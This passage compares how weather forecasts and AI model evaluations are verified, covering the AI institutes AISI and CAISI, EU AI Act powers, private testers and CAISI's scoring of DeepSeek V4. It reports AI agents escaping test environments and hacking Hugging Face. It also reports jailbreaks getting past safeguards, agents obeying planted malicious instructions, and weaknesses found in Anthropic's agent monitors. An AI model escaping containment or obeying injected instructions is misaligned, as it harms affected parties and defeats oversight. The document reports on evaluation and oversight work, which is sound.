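The error is the difference between the forecast probability and the result, which is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 1, and one who does no better than forecasting the average scores 0.

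| Season and days ahead | Weather Service | Weather Channel | CustomWeather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cool, 1 day | 0.469 | 0.420 | 0.438 |
| Cool, 3 days | 0.329 | 0.269 | 0.345 |
| Warm, 1 day | 0.358 | 0.330 | 0.312 |
| Warm, 3 days | 0.223 | 0.199 | 0.255 |

The Weather Service beat the Weather Channel in every row. The comparison slightly favored it in western states, where its forecasts began up to three hours sooner after the researchers collected them, but it also won in the north-east, where the timing was identical. The researchers concluded that in most cases the channel added no skill to the government's forecasts. The channel was still the country's most popular source of online weather, with 41 million visitors a month.

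Commercial forecasters did better in some comparisons. CustomWeather scored best three days ahead in both seasons, but its forecasts covered 24 hours and the others covered 12, so the scores are not strictly comparable. It could also distinguish between chances of rain one percentage point apart. The Weather Channel scored best one and two days ahead in California and Nevada in the cool season, despite its later start. The Weather Service had its own bias towards dry weather. In the warm season, its three-day forecasts gave an average 15.8% chance of rain, but rain fell 21.9% of the time. Part of that gap may come from its habit of leaving small chances blank, which the researchers counted as zero.

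A customer could find other rankings. *Verification of Public Weather Forecasts Available Via the Media* (Brooks, Witt and Eilts, 1997) compared about a year of forecasts for Oklahoma City and found no clear winner. AccuWeather's *Analysis of Combined One to Five Day Out Global Temperature Probability* (2020) ranks AccuWeather first among five providers at predicting rain. A company has good reason to publicise a comparison it won, just as a bond issuer has good reason to publish only its best rating, so a ranking by someone with nothing to sell is more trustworthy.

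### India's two monsoon forecasters

India gets about three quarters of its annual rain from the south-west monsoon, between June and September. The India Meteorological Department, a government agency, forecasts when the monsoon will reach the southern state of Kerala and how much rain it will bring. Skymet, a private company founded in 2003, does the same.

Skymet announced on 28 May 2018 that the monsoon had arrived, while the India Meteorological Department gave the date as 29 May. Deccan Herald's *Skymet, IMD differ on monsoon arrival date* lists the official criteria. After 10 May, at least 60% of 14 weather stations must record 2.5 millimetres of rain on two consecutive days. Wind and the heat that the earth radiates into space must also meet set conditions. Skymet said the weather already met all the criteria.

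The one-day difference did not matter to most farmers, and no neutral body ruled on who was right. A table by the India Meteorological Department (2020) gives 29 May as both the forecast date and the actual date, but the department both made the forecast and declared the monsoon's arrival. This does not mean it cheated, but its claim to have been right to within four days in 14 of the 15 years from 2005 to 2019 is weaker evidence than a similar record judged by somebody else.

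Forecasts of total monsoon rainfall were easier to check, because they could be compared with rain gauge readings. In April 2018 the India Meteorological Department forecast 97% of the long-term average and Skymet forecast 100%, as Business Standard noted. The actual figure was 91%, so the department was closer, but both had predicted a normal season and it turned out dry. At the beginning of August Skymet cut its forecast to 92%. The department kept to 97%, according to Bloomberg's *India's Monsoon Falls Short of Forecasts for a Second Year*, even though the first half of the season had been dry. Skymet's revised forecast was closer, but the total was easier to predict by then.

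The department's error exceeded the margin of four percentage points it had given for its May forecast. The science minister still told parliament that this forecast had been mostly accurate (Ministry of Earth Sciences, 2018).

*Will the Weather Gods Smile or Frown?* (Bajaj, Suganthi and colleagues, 2019), by four economists at India's central bank, compares forecasts from 2013 to 2018 using a measure of typical error that gives large misses extra weight. The error was 8.7 percentage points for Skymet's April forecasts, 7.0 for the department's April forecasts and 6.0 for its later ones. The paper's rainfall figures imply that forecasting "100%" every April would have produced an error of 9.0. Skymet barely improved on that, and six years is too short a record to show that the department was really better.

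The same economists found that American and Australian government forecasters did better at anticipating India's extreme years. Those agencies were predicting El Niño, a warming of the Pacific that often accompanies droughts in India, but fewer than half of El Niño events bring India a shortage of rain. The score counted the extreme years the agencies caught and ignored false alarms, a method that would also have made Finley's tornado forecasts look better.

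None of this seems to have damaged either forecaster much. Kerala decided to pay private companies after floods there in 2018 and 2019. In May 2020 the state called the India Meteorological Department's information inadequate, The Hindu reported. The department replied that it had already decided to set up 100 automatic weather stations there, following a request from the state after the 2018 floods. In June Kerala approved 9.5 million rupees for a year of data from Skymet, IBM and Earth Networks, according to Onmanorama's *Kerala ditches IMD, sanctions Rs 95 lakh to buy weather data* (2020). A Kerala official told ETV Bharat that the state had not abandoned the department and would keep using its information. This makes sense for someone managing floods, because a second, partly independent forecast can be worth buying even from a forecaster no better than the first.

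Skymet and the department continued to argue over when the monsoon had started. In 2020 Skymet again announced it before the department did (Deccan Chronicle, *Has the monsoon arrived in Kerala?*, 2020). In 2022 the department announced it first, and the department's head denied Skymet's charge that the announcement was too early (Rediff, 2022). That December a member of parliament asked what the government was doing to prevent conflicting forecasts.

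By June 2026 Skymet had 1.72 million subscribers on YouTube, compared with the India Meteorological Department's 97,800, according to ThePrint's *Who is your weather forecaster for today?*. Skymet's daily videos drew at least 100,000 views, while the department's rarely reached a thousand. Skymet runs about 6,000 weather stations but, like other private forecasters, relies heavily on government data. That month the department said the monsoon would reach Mumbai within days of 8 June. It arrived on 23 June, as a university research centre and few others had predicted. Skymet had won its larger audience mainly by explaining the weather in a way people liked, but it had not shown that its forecasts were better.

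### Reserving warnings by law

Private companies in Japan may forecast the weather, including very heavy rain, but with narrow exceptions only the Japan Meteorological Agency may issue a public warning of dangerous weather. Under the Meteorological Service Act, a company needs a licence from the agency to make forecasts. Licensed companies must use forecasters who have passed a state examination, which a 1993 reform created.

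When only the state agency may issue warnings, people who hear one do not have to work out who sent it or whether to believe the sender. American users of AccuWeather's app lacked that certainty in February 2018. But if the agency misses a danger, a private forecaster who spots it cannot call the alarm a warning. Japan's law reduces this risk by letting private forecasts circulate, unlike the American order that kept Cuban storm messages off the telegraph before the Galveston hurricane.

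In 2015 Germany's national weather service, the Deutscher Wetterdienst, released a free app without advertising that combined warnings with general forecasts. WetterOnline, a private company that earned money from advertising, sued. In March 2020 the Federal Court of Justice ruled that the law allowed the service to offer warnings for free but required it to charge for general forecasts. Users could still get warnings for free, or make a one-time payment of about two euros for the full app.

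This is much milder than the Santorum bill, because the state service can still make ordinary forecasts and sell them to the public. It protects private firms from a free competitor while keeping warnings available to people who would not pay. The warnings may still reach slightly fewer people, because people open a weather app mostly for ordinary forecasts, and someone who already uses another app for those may not install a second one for the rare storm.

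### Hurricane Dorian and the unsigned statement

American law left the Weather Service free to publish but did not protect it from its own government. On 1 September 2019, as Hurricane Dorian approached the east coast, President Trump wrote on Twitter that Alabama was among the states that would "most likely be hit (much) harder than anticipated". About twenty minutes later, the Weather Service's Birmingham office wrote that Alabama would see no impact from Dorian, and the hurricane did stay far to the east. The office's forecasters later said they had been answering worried members of the public and did not know the alarm had come from the president.

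Three days later Trump displayed an official map on which somebody had used a black marker to extend the storm's possible path into Alabama. On 6 September NOAA issued an unsigned statement saying that the Birmingham office had spoken "in absolute terms" that did not match the probabilities in the best forecasts available.

There was a little truth in this, because some of the government's maps had given part of Alabama a slight chance of tropical-storm-force winds. A strictly worded forecast would have said an impact was very unlikely. But a slight chance does not support "most likely". The risk to nearly everyone in Alabama was too small to justify precautions, and the Birmingham forecasters had given advice people could use. Uccellini publicly defended them three days after the statement.

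In the summer of 2020, a panel from the independent National Academy of Public Administration found that Neil Jacobs, NOAA's acting head, and a senior communications official had violated the agency's scientific integrity policy. They had helped to release the statement without consulting the Birmingham forecasters it criticised. The same summer, the inspector general of the Commerce Department, which oversees NOAA, found that the department had pressed NOAA to issue the statement after the White House intervened. Jacobs stayed in his post until the administration left office.

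The public could detect the interference because the Birmingham office had already published its forecast, which turned out to be correct. If officials had changed the message before publication, the public would have seen only one version. When a state institute clears its verdict on an AI model with a ministry before publishing, outsiders have no earlier version to compare with the published one.

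Davis argues that the affair also helped private weather companies, because they profit when people lose confidence in the Weather Service. The companies may have gained some customers, but the loss of confidence could also have hurt them, since they use the agency's data and pass on its warnings.

### AccuWeather declines to take over

AccuWeather made this dependence clear in 2024. Project 2025, a conservative plan for the next Republican administration, proposed that the Weather Service fully commercialise its forecasting and cited AccuWeather as an example of what private companies could do. AccuWeather replied that it had never suggested this, did not agree with it, and had not given the plan permission to use its name. In *In Celebration*, Joel Myers, the company's founder, and Mary Glackin of the American Meteorological Society had already endorsed a division of labour in which the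 Weather Service produces the public warnings, private companies deliver nearly all of them, and some of those companies sell more specific warnings to their clients.

AccuWeather still wanted the agency to do less. The company's statement listed data, computer models and severe weather warnings as the government's proper work and called the rest "distracting activities". The Santorum bill divided the work in a similar way. AccuWeather described NOAA as just one of its 190 sources, but replacing government satellites and radar would have been expensive for the company.

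In the same statement, AccuWeather claimed that it gives better or earlier notice of dangerous weather than other sources more than 100 times a year. Its main example was Hurricane Beryl in 2024. It said it published a track 28 hours before the government did, with a 12% smaller average error. But a list of successes doesn't show how often its early forecasts were wrong, or how often the government was ahead. Willis Moore's officials made the same complaint about weather prophets more than a century earlier.

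In 2025 cuts were a more immediate threat to the Weather Service than a transfer of its work to companies. The agency lost more than 500 employees in the first months of Trump's second term, and some offices launched fewer weather balloons, which supply data to public and private forecasters. The government later allowed it to hire again. Trump also nominated Jacobs to lead NOAA again. Jacobs told senators he would do some things differently if the Dorian episode happened again, and the Senate confirmed him in October 2025. The administration had proposed cutting NOAA's budget by about a quarter, but in January 2026 Congress kept it close to its previous level.

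## Governments found AI institutes beside a growing field of private testers, 2023 to 2026

A government institute that wants to test an unreleased AI model usually has to ask the company that made it for access. When Britain and the United States set up such institutes in 2023, neither gave its institute a legal right to see the models. The European Union created such a right, which took effect in August 2026, but by early December the EU had not announced any tests under it.

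### Two institutes that depend on consent

AISI grew out of a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that the pace of development surprised even the company heads. He announced the institute that November at an international summit at Bletchley Park. By May 2026 it had about 100 staff from technology companies, universities and the intelligence agencies, and £360 million of government money, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). President Biden's 2023 executive order led to the American institute, which was due to receive about $10 million in 2026.

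In April 2024 the two institutes agreed to test models together and share access to them, according to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*. That August the American institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, MeriTalk reported. The institutes then ran their first joint pre-deployment tests, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1, and published the results in November and December.

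UK AISI had studied more than 30 systems by late 2025. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes asking models questions that the institute keeps private, giving them long tasks in simulated computer networks, and having specialists attack their safeguards. In one study, people without scientific training wrote instructions for a virus experiment, and those who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible set compared with those who had only the internet. AISI also found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested. One model took 40 times as much expert effort to break as another, although the two came out six months apart.

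State institutes can draw on secret knowledge about weapons and hacking that private testers rarely have. AISI works with Britain's security agencies, and CAISI's agreements allow it to test models in classified settings. But AISI withholds the details of its riskiest tests to prevent misuse, and it shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies. This makes those findings harder for outsiders to check, so they have to rely more on AISI's reputation.

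Both institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025. Britain's became the AI Security Institute on 14 February, according to UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons and cyberattacks rather than bias or freedom of speech. The American institute became CAISI that June. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that people expected it to turn from safety to speeding up AI, but it went on testing models. AISI's published work also stayed broad, and has since covered political persuasion, flattery by chatbots and AI's effect on workplace productivity. The new names are therefore poor evidence of what the institutes test, though they do show how easily a new government can redirect an institute that its predecessor created without legislation.

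On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers frequently gave CAISI versions with weaker safeguards or none. This makes a capability test more informative, because safeguards may cause a model to refuse tasks it is able to do.

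Developers did not have to take part in this testing. NIST describes the changes that companies make after testing as "voluntary product improvements", and AISI also calls its work with Anthropic and OpenAI voluntary. The companies decide what to hand over, and AISI's researchers do not learn how the companies train their best models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but kept it from the public because it might find and exploit security flaws. AISI was the only government body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to test it. The institute published its findings six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely. Voluntary testing can evidently produce useful results quickly, though the company chooses the testers.

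The choice matters because an institute that takes no fee can still have something to lose. A credit rating agency can gain a client's money by giving a favorable verdict, and AISI or CAISI could similarly gain early access to the next model. AISI has reported breaking the safeguards of every system it tested, which counts against this worry. But its trends report combines results from many systems and avoids comparing particular models or developers, so its findings can embarrass the industry without embarrassing any one company.

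A developer's consent matters much less once its model is public. Anyone can pay to test a released model, and anyone can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the trained model itself. CAISI could test DeepSeek V4 without an agreement with the company. It also risked less by publishing an unwelcome verdict on DeepSeek than on an American developer whose next model it hoped to see before release.

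### The EU's right to demand a model

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Article 91 of the act lets it demand documents and information. Under Article 92 it can also evaluate a model, after consulting a board of member states. It may do this for either of two reasons:

- to check whether the developer is obeying the act, if the information it obtained under Article 91 was insufficient
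- to investigate EU-wide dangers from the most capable models, which the act calls models with systemic risk.

The act also creates a scientific panel of independent experts, which can send the AI Office a formal alert about a dangerous model. An alert is the act's main example of a reason to investigate, but the AI Office does not have to wait for one. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the Commission to appoint outside experts, including panel members, to evaluate the model. The Commission can request access through an API, the connection that software developers normally use, or by deeper technical means, including source code. A developer that refuses can be fined. A further regulation covers how developers must provide access and how the Commission selects experts. It came into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings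 Implementing Act*.

The European Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). It can also order a developer to reduce a risk, restrict sales of a model, withdraw it or recall it. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, published by the Commission, describes these as tools for cases where technical discussions with a developer have not been enough.

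So far the AI Office has publicly used only its power to request information. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by the lawyer Andreas Mätzler. Later that year it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents had escaped from test environments. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The scientific panel, which the Commission appointed in June, contributed some of the questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to say how often their models had broken out, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed since.

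In November an open letter from several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers urged the EU to go further and use evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises their argument that the act's most demanding duties rely on what developers declare about themselves, and that the EU needs to be able to verify it. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that formal investigations could open that month.

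The AI Act may also not cover the incidents. It mainly regulates models that companies put on the European market, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether it applies to a model that escapes during testing. The AI Office is also short of staff. The unit responsible for using the new powers had 36 people when they took effect, The Next Web reported. AISI, which cannot compel anyone, had almost three times as many. Outside experts can make up for some of the shortage, but the AI Office still needs people who can choose them well and judge their work.

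The EU relies on its own evaluations and on evaluators that developers bring in. Most developers of the most capable models have signed a code of practice, which they can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code commits them to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". It makes exceptions, including one for a developer that has searched for a suitable evaluator and found none.

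"Qualified" and "independent" are both hard to define. In July 2026 the AI Office presented experts from 19 organisations with a draft system for scoring evaluators on both. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* (2026) states that evaluators should be free from the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence. If the AI Office applied this strictly, an evaluator that earned most of its income from one developer would be unlikely to qualify. The experts suggested criteria for scoring financial independence, and the AI Office says its views may still change.

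### Testers outside government

Outside Europe, developers have mostly decided for themselves when to invite private testers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise outside evaluations "as appropriate" in their safety policies, and OpenAI promises them "when available and feasible". The developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), recommends them "where appropriate". A developer can reject an evaluation as inappropriate without breaking any of these promises.

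The testers do different kinds of work. METR measures how well models can act on their own, Apollo Research looks mainly for deception, and Irregular specialises in hacking. Artificial Analysis ranks models by ability, speed and price. Scale AI sells training data to developers and also ranks their models. Audit and certification firms, such as Deloitte and TÜV, mostly examine an organisation's procedures.

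| | Legal form in 2025 | Main payers in 2025 | Access | What it publishes | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Nonprofit | Donors | Usually through an API; developers' offices twice in 2026 | Methods and detailed reports | None |
| Apollo Research | Founded as a nonprofit in 2023 | Donors | Early versions of some models | Research papers; findings also appear in developers' reports | None |
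| Irregular | Company | Investors and clients, including developers | Early versions of some models | Some research; findings also appear in developers' reports | None |
| Artificial Analysis | Company | Subscribers and firms that commission tests | Mostly the same as customers | Public rankings | None |
| Scale AI | Company, 49% owned by Meta | Buyers of data and testing, including developers | Mostly the same as customers | Public rankings, some from held-out benchmarks | None |
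| Large audit and certification firms | Mostly partnerships and companies | The organisation they assess | Documents, staff and records | Usually a certificate or short opinion | None over general-purpose models, but they can refuse a certificate |

A certificate from one of the large firms can easily mislead, because the common international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, applies to an organisation's management system. A developer can be certified without the certifier testing whether its models could help somebody make a weapon. TÜV Rheinland similarly certified PIP's breast implants without testing the implants themselves.

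Meta's stake in Scale AI is a problem for anyone using Scale AI's rankings to compare Meta's models with those of its rivals. The stake doesn't make the rankings wrong, but where they depend on questions Scale AI keeps private, readers have to trust the company.

Nonprofits do much of the best-known testing for dangerous abilities. Besides METR, they include SecureBio, which tests biological knowledge, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might work against their users. Disputes over weather forecasts and hospital inspections were mostly between a government and organisations that sold their services, whereas disputes over AI testing involve governments, companies and nonprofits. All three face outside pressure, and critics have questioned even METR's independence. If all three agreed that a model was dangerous, it would be hard to explain their agreement by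 pressure on any one of them. Agreement that a model was safe would be less convincing, because all three may depend on developers for early access.

The three groups also borrow from one another. AISI's trends report uses METR's method for measuring the length of task a model can handle. Testers estimate how long each task would take a human expert, then find the length at which the model succeeds half the time. AISI found that this length was doubling about every eight months for hacking tasks, from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. METR has found similar growth in other kinds of work. Because the tasks differ, the agreement gives both findings some support, but a flaw in the shared method could affect both. AISI has also worked with Irregular to study how much computing power testers need to bring out a model's hacking ability.

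*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside assessments focus on what models can do and, increasingly, how they tend to behave, but pay comparatively little attention to how companies manage risk. Developers' reports often leave out how the outside tests worked. Companies also frequently update a system without letting outsiders reassess it, so a published verdict may apply to a version no longer in use.

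### Inside the developers' offices

Most outside testers have used an API, which shows them little of what a developer does with its own models before release. In March 2026, by contrast, a METR staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking some of the systems that monitor the company's internal AI agents, and found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about.

In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. Working on site helped, but OpenAI still controlled what they could see. They could not question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. There was also so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

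Charnock and colleagues call these visits embedded assessments and recommend making them continuous. Assessors would have access similar to that of the developer's own risk assessors and would publish a detailed report at least every three months. The developer could remove sensitive information from a report, but not findings it disliked. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to host such assessments, and in November the European Commission's AI Office asked experts for advice on them in its *Call for participants*.

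Inspectors work on site at nuclear plants, banks and slaughterhouses, usually with a legal right to be there. An embedded AI evaluator works at the developer's invitation and can also become too close to the developer. Medicare gave up some independence when it replaced re-inspections with direct observation, but embedded assessments can avoid this loss if other testers continue to examine the models separately.

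An Illinois measure, SB 315, requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit whether they follow the measure's rules, which include publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, as bond issuers do with credit rating agencies. The audit covers compliance with the rules, so a developer could pass while selling a model that METR or AISI considered dangerous.

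### What companies did with the findings

A finding may have little effect if the developer can ignore it. Stephen Casper and three co-authors tried to measure how often this happens in the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026. They extracted 1,120 separate findings from 449 reports on advanced models, written by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026.

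Most of these did not warn about a particular model. The team picked out 211 unfavourable test results that concerned an identifiable model or developer and might indicate a safety hazard under developers' published policies. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for a significant risk. The team then looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on who could use it. A response counted only if the company had publicly described it and linked it to the finding.

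The team found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings (86%). It also found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 unfavourable results, and that only one of those cases led to binding action.

The 86% may include warnings that companies acted on, because a developer that quietly fixed a problem, or announced a fix without crediting the outsider who found it, would count as having done nothing. Xander Davies, who leads the AISI team that attacks safeguards, suggested that this happens when he said of the companies, "They try to fix it, report something back to us." AISI also keeps many of its findings private, so a study of published reports would miss them and any repairs that followed. Developers also had less time to respond to findings from the summer of 2026 than to those from 2023.

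The 25 documented responses also call for caution, because a company saying it has added a safeguard does not show that the safeguard works. Whether a response is "proportionate" is a matter of judgment, so another team might have counted differently. Casper also co-wrote the paper recommending embedded assessments, so the two works are not independent arguments for giving evaluators a stronger position.

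Outsiders usually cannot tell whether a developer has fixed a fault that an evaluator reported. Casper and colleagues recommend formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing faults and checking the fixes, like those in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. Medicare, for example, will require a plan of correction from hospital accreditors with low scores.

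## Government and private testers rate the same Chinese models, 2025 to 2026

In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V4 Pro, an open-weight model. Testers soon estimated that it trailed the best American models by anywhere from two to eight months. They disagreed about its capability, which is evidence about how dangerous it is but does not establish that it is dangerous.

### CAISI's first DeepSeek report

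CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models on 30 September 2025. It tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4, on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

In CAISI's safeguard tests, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting past refusals, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that model were also 12 times more likely than the American models to obey malicious instructions planted to divert them from the user's task.

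Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, said the report made clear that "American AI dominates" and showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The safeguard results support a warning to companies that build agents on DeepSeek's models. But Lutnick's statement gave sceptics a reason to doubt CAISI's next verdict.

That November CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. NIST reported that it was the best Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's.

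### Two months or eight

CAISI's eight-month estimate, published on 1 May 2026, came from matching V4 Pro with GPT-5. The two-month figure was CAISI's reading of DeepSeek's own data, in which V4 was level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), makes a more modest claim, putting V4 about three to six months behind the leading models in reasoning. It also says that V4 came close to Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, in the company's internal tests of agents. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* found this broadly consistent with estimates of a seven-month American lead. DeepSeek and CAISI therefore disagreed less than CAISI's comparison suggests.

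The gap between American and Chinese models looked smaller in private ratings than in CAISI's. Artificial Analysis's *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gave V4 Pro 52 points on the company's index, which combines several tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 led with 60, and the best models from Anthropic and Google had 57. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* noted that the gap was widening on CAISI's chart but had stayed fairly steady on Artificial Analysis's.

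### How CAISI scores a model

CAISI used an approach based on item response theory, a method from educational testing. When many students sit exams made up of different questions, statisticians can estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. CAISI treats models as the students and tasks as the questions. If a model's ability is θ and a task's difficulty is δ, the model's chance of solving the task is

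p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

This is the logistic function. It gives a 50% chance of success when ability equals difficulty, and the chance approaches 100% as ability rises above difficulty and 0% as it falls below. The odds of success, p ÷ (1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference between their abilities.

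CAISI reports ability on a scale where every 200 points multiply the odds by three. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 scored 800, a gap of 460 points:

3^(460 ÷ 200) = 3^2.3 ≈ 12.5.

GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task should therefore be about 12.5 times V4's. How large that looks in percentages depends on how hard the task is:

| V4's chance of solving the task | GPT-5.5's chance | Difference |
|---|---|---|
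| 90% | 99% | 9 points |
| 50% | 93% | 43 points |
| 10% | 58% | 48 points |

Two testers who measure perfectly will still disagree about the gap between the two models if one uses easy tasks, where the gap is small, and the other uses hard tasks, where it is large.

### Both verdicts from one table

CAISI gave V4 nine tests. Here are its results, with the three maths contests averaged:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
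|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (advanced science questions) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| FrontierScience (olympiad and research problems) | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Three maths contests | 98% | 94% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, held out) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language, held out) | 78% | 60% | 44% |

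On the six tests in the first four rows, V4 averaged 88% and Opus 4.6 averaged 87%. Those tests alone would suggest that V4 had caught up with a model less than three months older. On the other three tests, V4 averaged 41% and Opus 4.6 averaged 56%. CAISI's own measurements therefore support something like the two-month verdict as well as the eight-month one, depending on which tests the reader counts.

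Part of the contrast comes from the percentage scale. GPT-5.5 led V4 by 6 points on GPQA-Diamond and by 34 on PortBench, which makes the second gap look almost six times as large. GPT-5.5's odds of success were 2.7 times V4's on GPQA-Diamond and 4.5 times V4's on PortBench. Both ratios are below 12.5, partly because each test mixes easy and hard tasks. Suppose GPT-5.5's odds are 12.5 times V4's on every task, and V4 has a 90% chance of success on half the tasks and a 10% chance on the rest. V4 would score 50% overall and GPT-5.5 would score 79%, and the odds calculated from those totals would differ by a factor of only 3.7.

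V4 still did relatively worse on PortBench after this correction. V4 may have memorised answers to some public tests, but it also did badly on the hacking challenges, which CAISI did not describe as held out. DeepSeek also reported that V4 scored 95% on a maths contest from February 2026, two months before the model's release, so memorisation probably doesn't explain all of its strength in maths.

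The other explanation is that V4 is good at answering questions and weaker at long practical tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports signs of this. On 70 short hacking tasks, V4 did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In a simulated attack on a company network, it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best hacking models. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

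CAISI's weighting also affected the size of GPT-5.5's lead. CAISI weighted its five subjects equally, and the tests within each subject equally. For these nine tests, that gives half the total weight to the three on which V4 did worst, because the puzzles were the only test of abstract reasoning and the challenges were the only test of hacking. The three maths contests share a fifth. GPT-5.5's average score is 20 points above V4's under this weighting, and 14 points above if each test counts equally. CAISI had no reason to count maths three times merely because it used three contests, but someone who cares mainly about maths could reasonably weight the tests differently.

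### Objections to CAISI's verdict

Nobody outside CAISI can rerun PortBench, because CAISI built the test and keeps it private. In May CAISI promised to describe PortBench and give a fuller account of its statistical method. Its joint assessment of another Chinese model in July only referred readers to earlier reports for the method. The US government halted CAISI's public reports in 2026, which makes a fuller account less likely.

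To show that it had run V4 properly, CAISI also repeated GPQA-Diamond and got 90%, compared with DeepSeek's 90.1%. This makes a faulty installation unlikely, but GPQA-Diamond only tests question answering, while PortBench and the hacking challenges require a model to use software tools. On SWE-Bench Verified, which also requires tools, DeepSeek reported 80.6% for V4 and CAISI measured 74%. For Opus 4.6 the difference was much smaller, 80.8% in DeepSeek's table and 79% in CAISI's. DeepSeek tested V4 with its own agent software, while CAISI used the same standard software for every model, which is fair in one sense but may suit some models better than others. This could explain a few points of the 34-point PortBench gap, but probably not all of it.

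CAISI compared V4's cost with that of only one American model, GPT-5.4 mini, because it excluded those that did much worse than V4 on public tests or cost much more per unit of text. V4 was cheaper on five of the seven tests, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. By excluding expensive models, CAISI left out a comparison many buyers would want. Artificial Analysis (2026) spent $1,071 running its index on V4 and $4,811 on Anthropic's Opus 4.7. Several other open-weight models were cheaper than V4, but CAISI compared V4 only with American models.

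The Decoder wrote that CAISI probably had a political agenda of its own. CAISI had already said that it chose its tests before seeing the results. That would have stopped it from dropping tests on which V4 did well, although outsiders have to take its word. It would not have stopped CAISI from picking subjects in which it knew DeepSeek was weak, and its 2025 report had found DeepSeek's models furthest behind in software engineering and hacking. But a government worried about security would want to test both subjects anyway, so their inclusion doesn't show bias.

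The findings on price count somewhat in CAISI's favour. In 2025 it reported that an American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. In 2026 it reported that V4 was usually cheaper than its American rival, a result Lutnick is unlikely to have wanted to announce.

### Epoch AI and the trouble with months

An outside estimate broadly supports CAISI's findings. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that the best Chinese models since 2023 had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. Because Epoch's index combines many benchmarks by fitting S-shaped curves like CAISI's, it is a better check on CAISI's choice of tests than on this type of method.

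Epoch AI also found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of only four months. Both averages can be right because they cover different periods and different groups of models.

| Assessor | What it compared | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, from DeepSeek's data | V4 Pro on tests DeepSeek chose | About 2 months |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro in reasoning | 3 to 6 months |
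| AISI | V4 Pro on short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | V4 Pro in a simulated network attack | At least 7 months |
| CAISI | V4 Pro in five subjects | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
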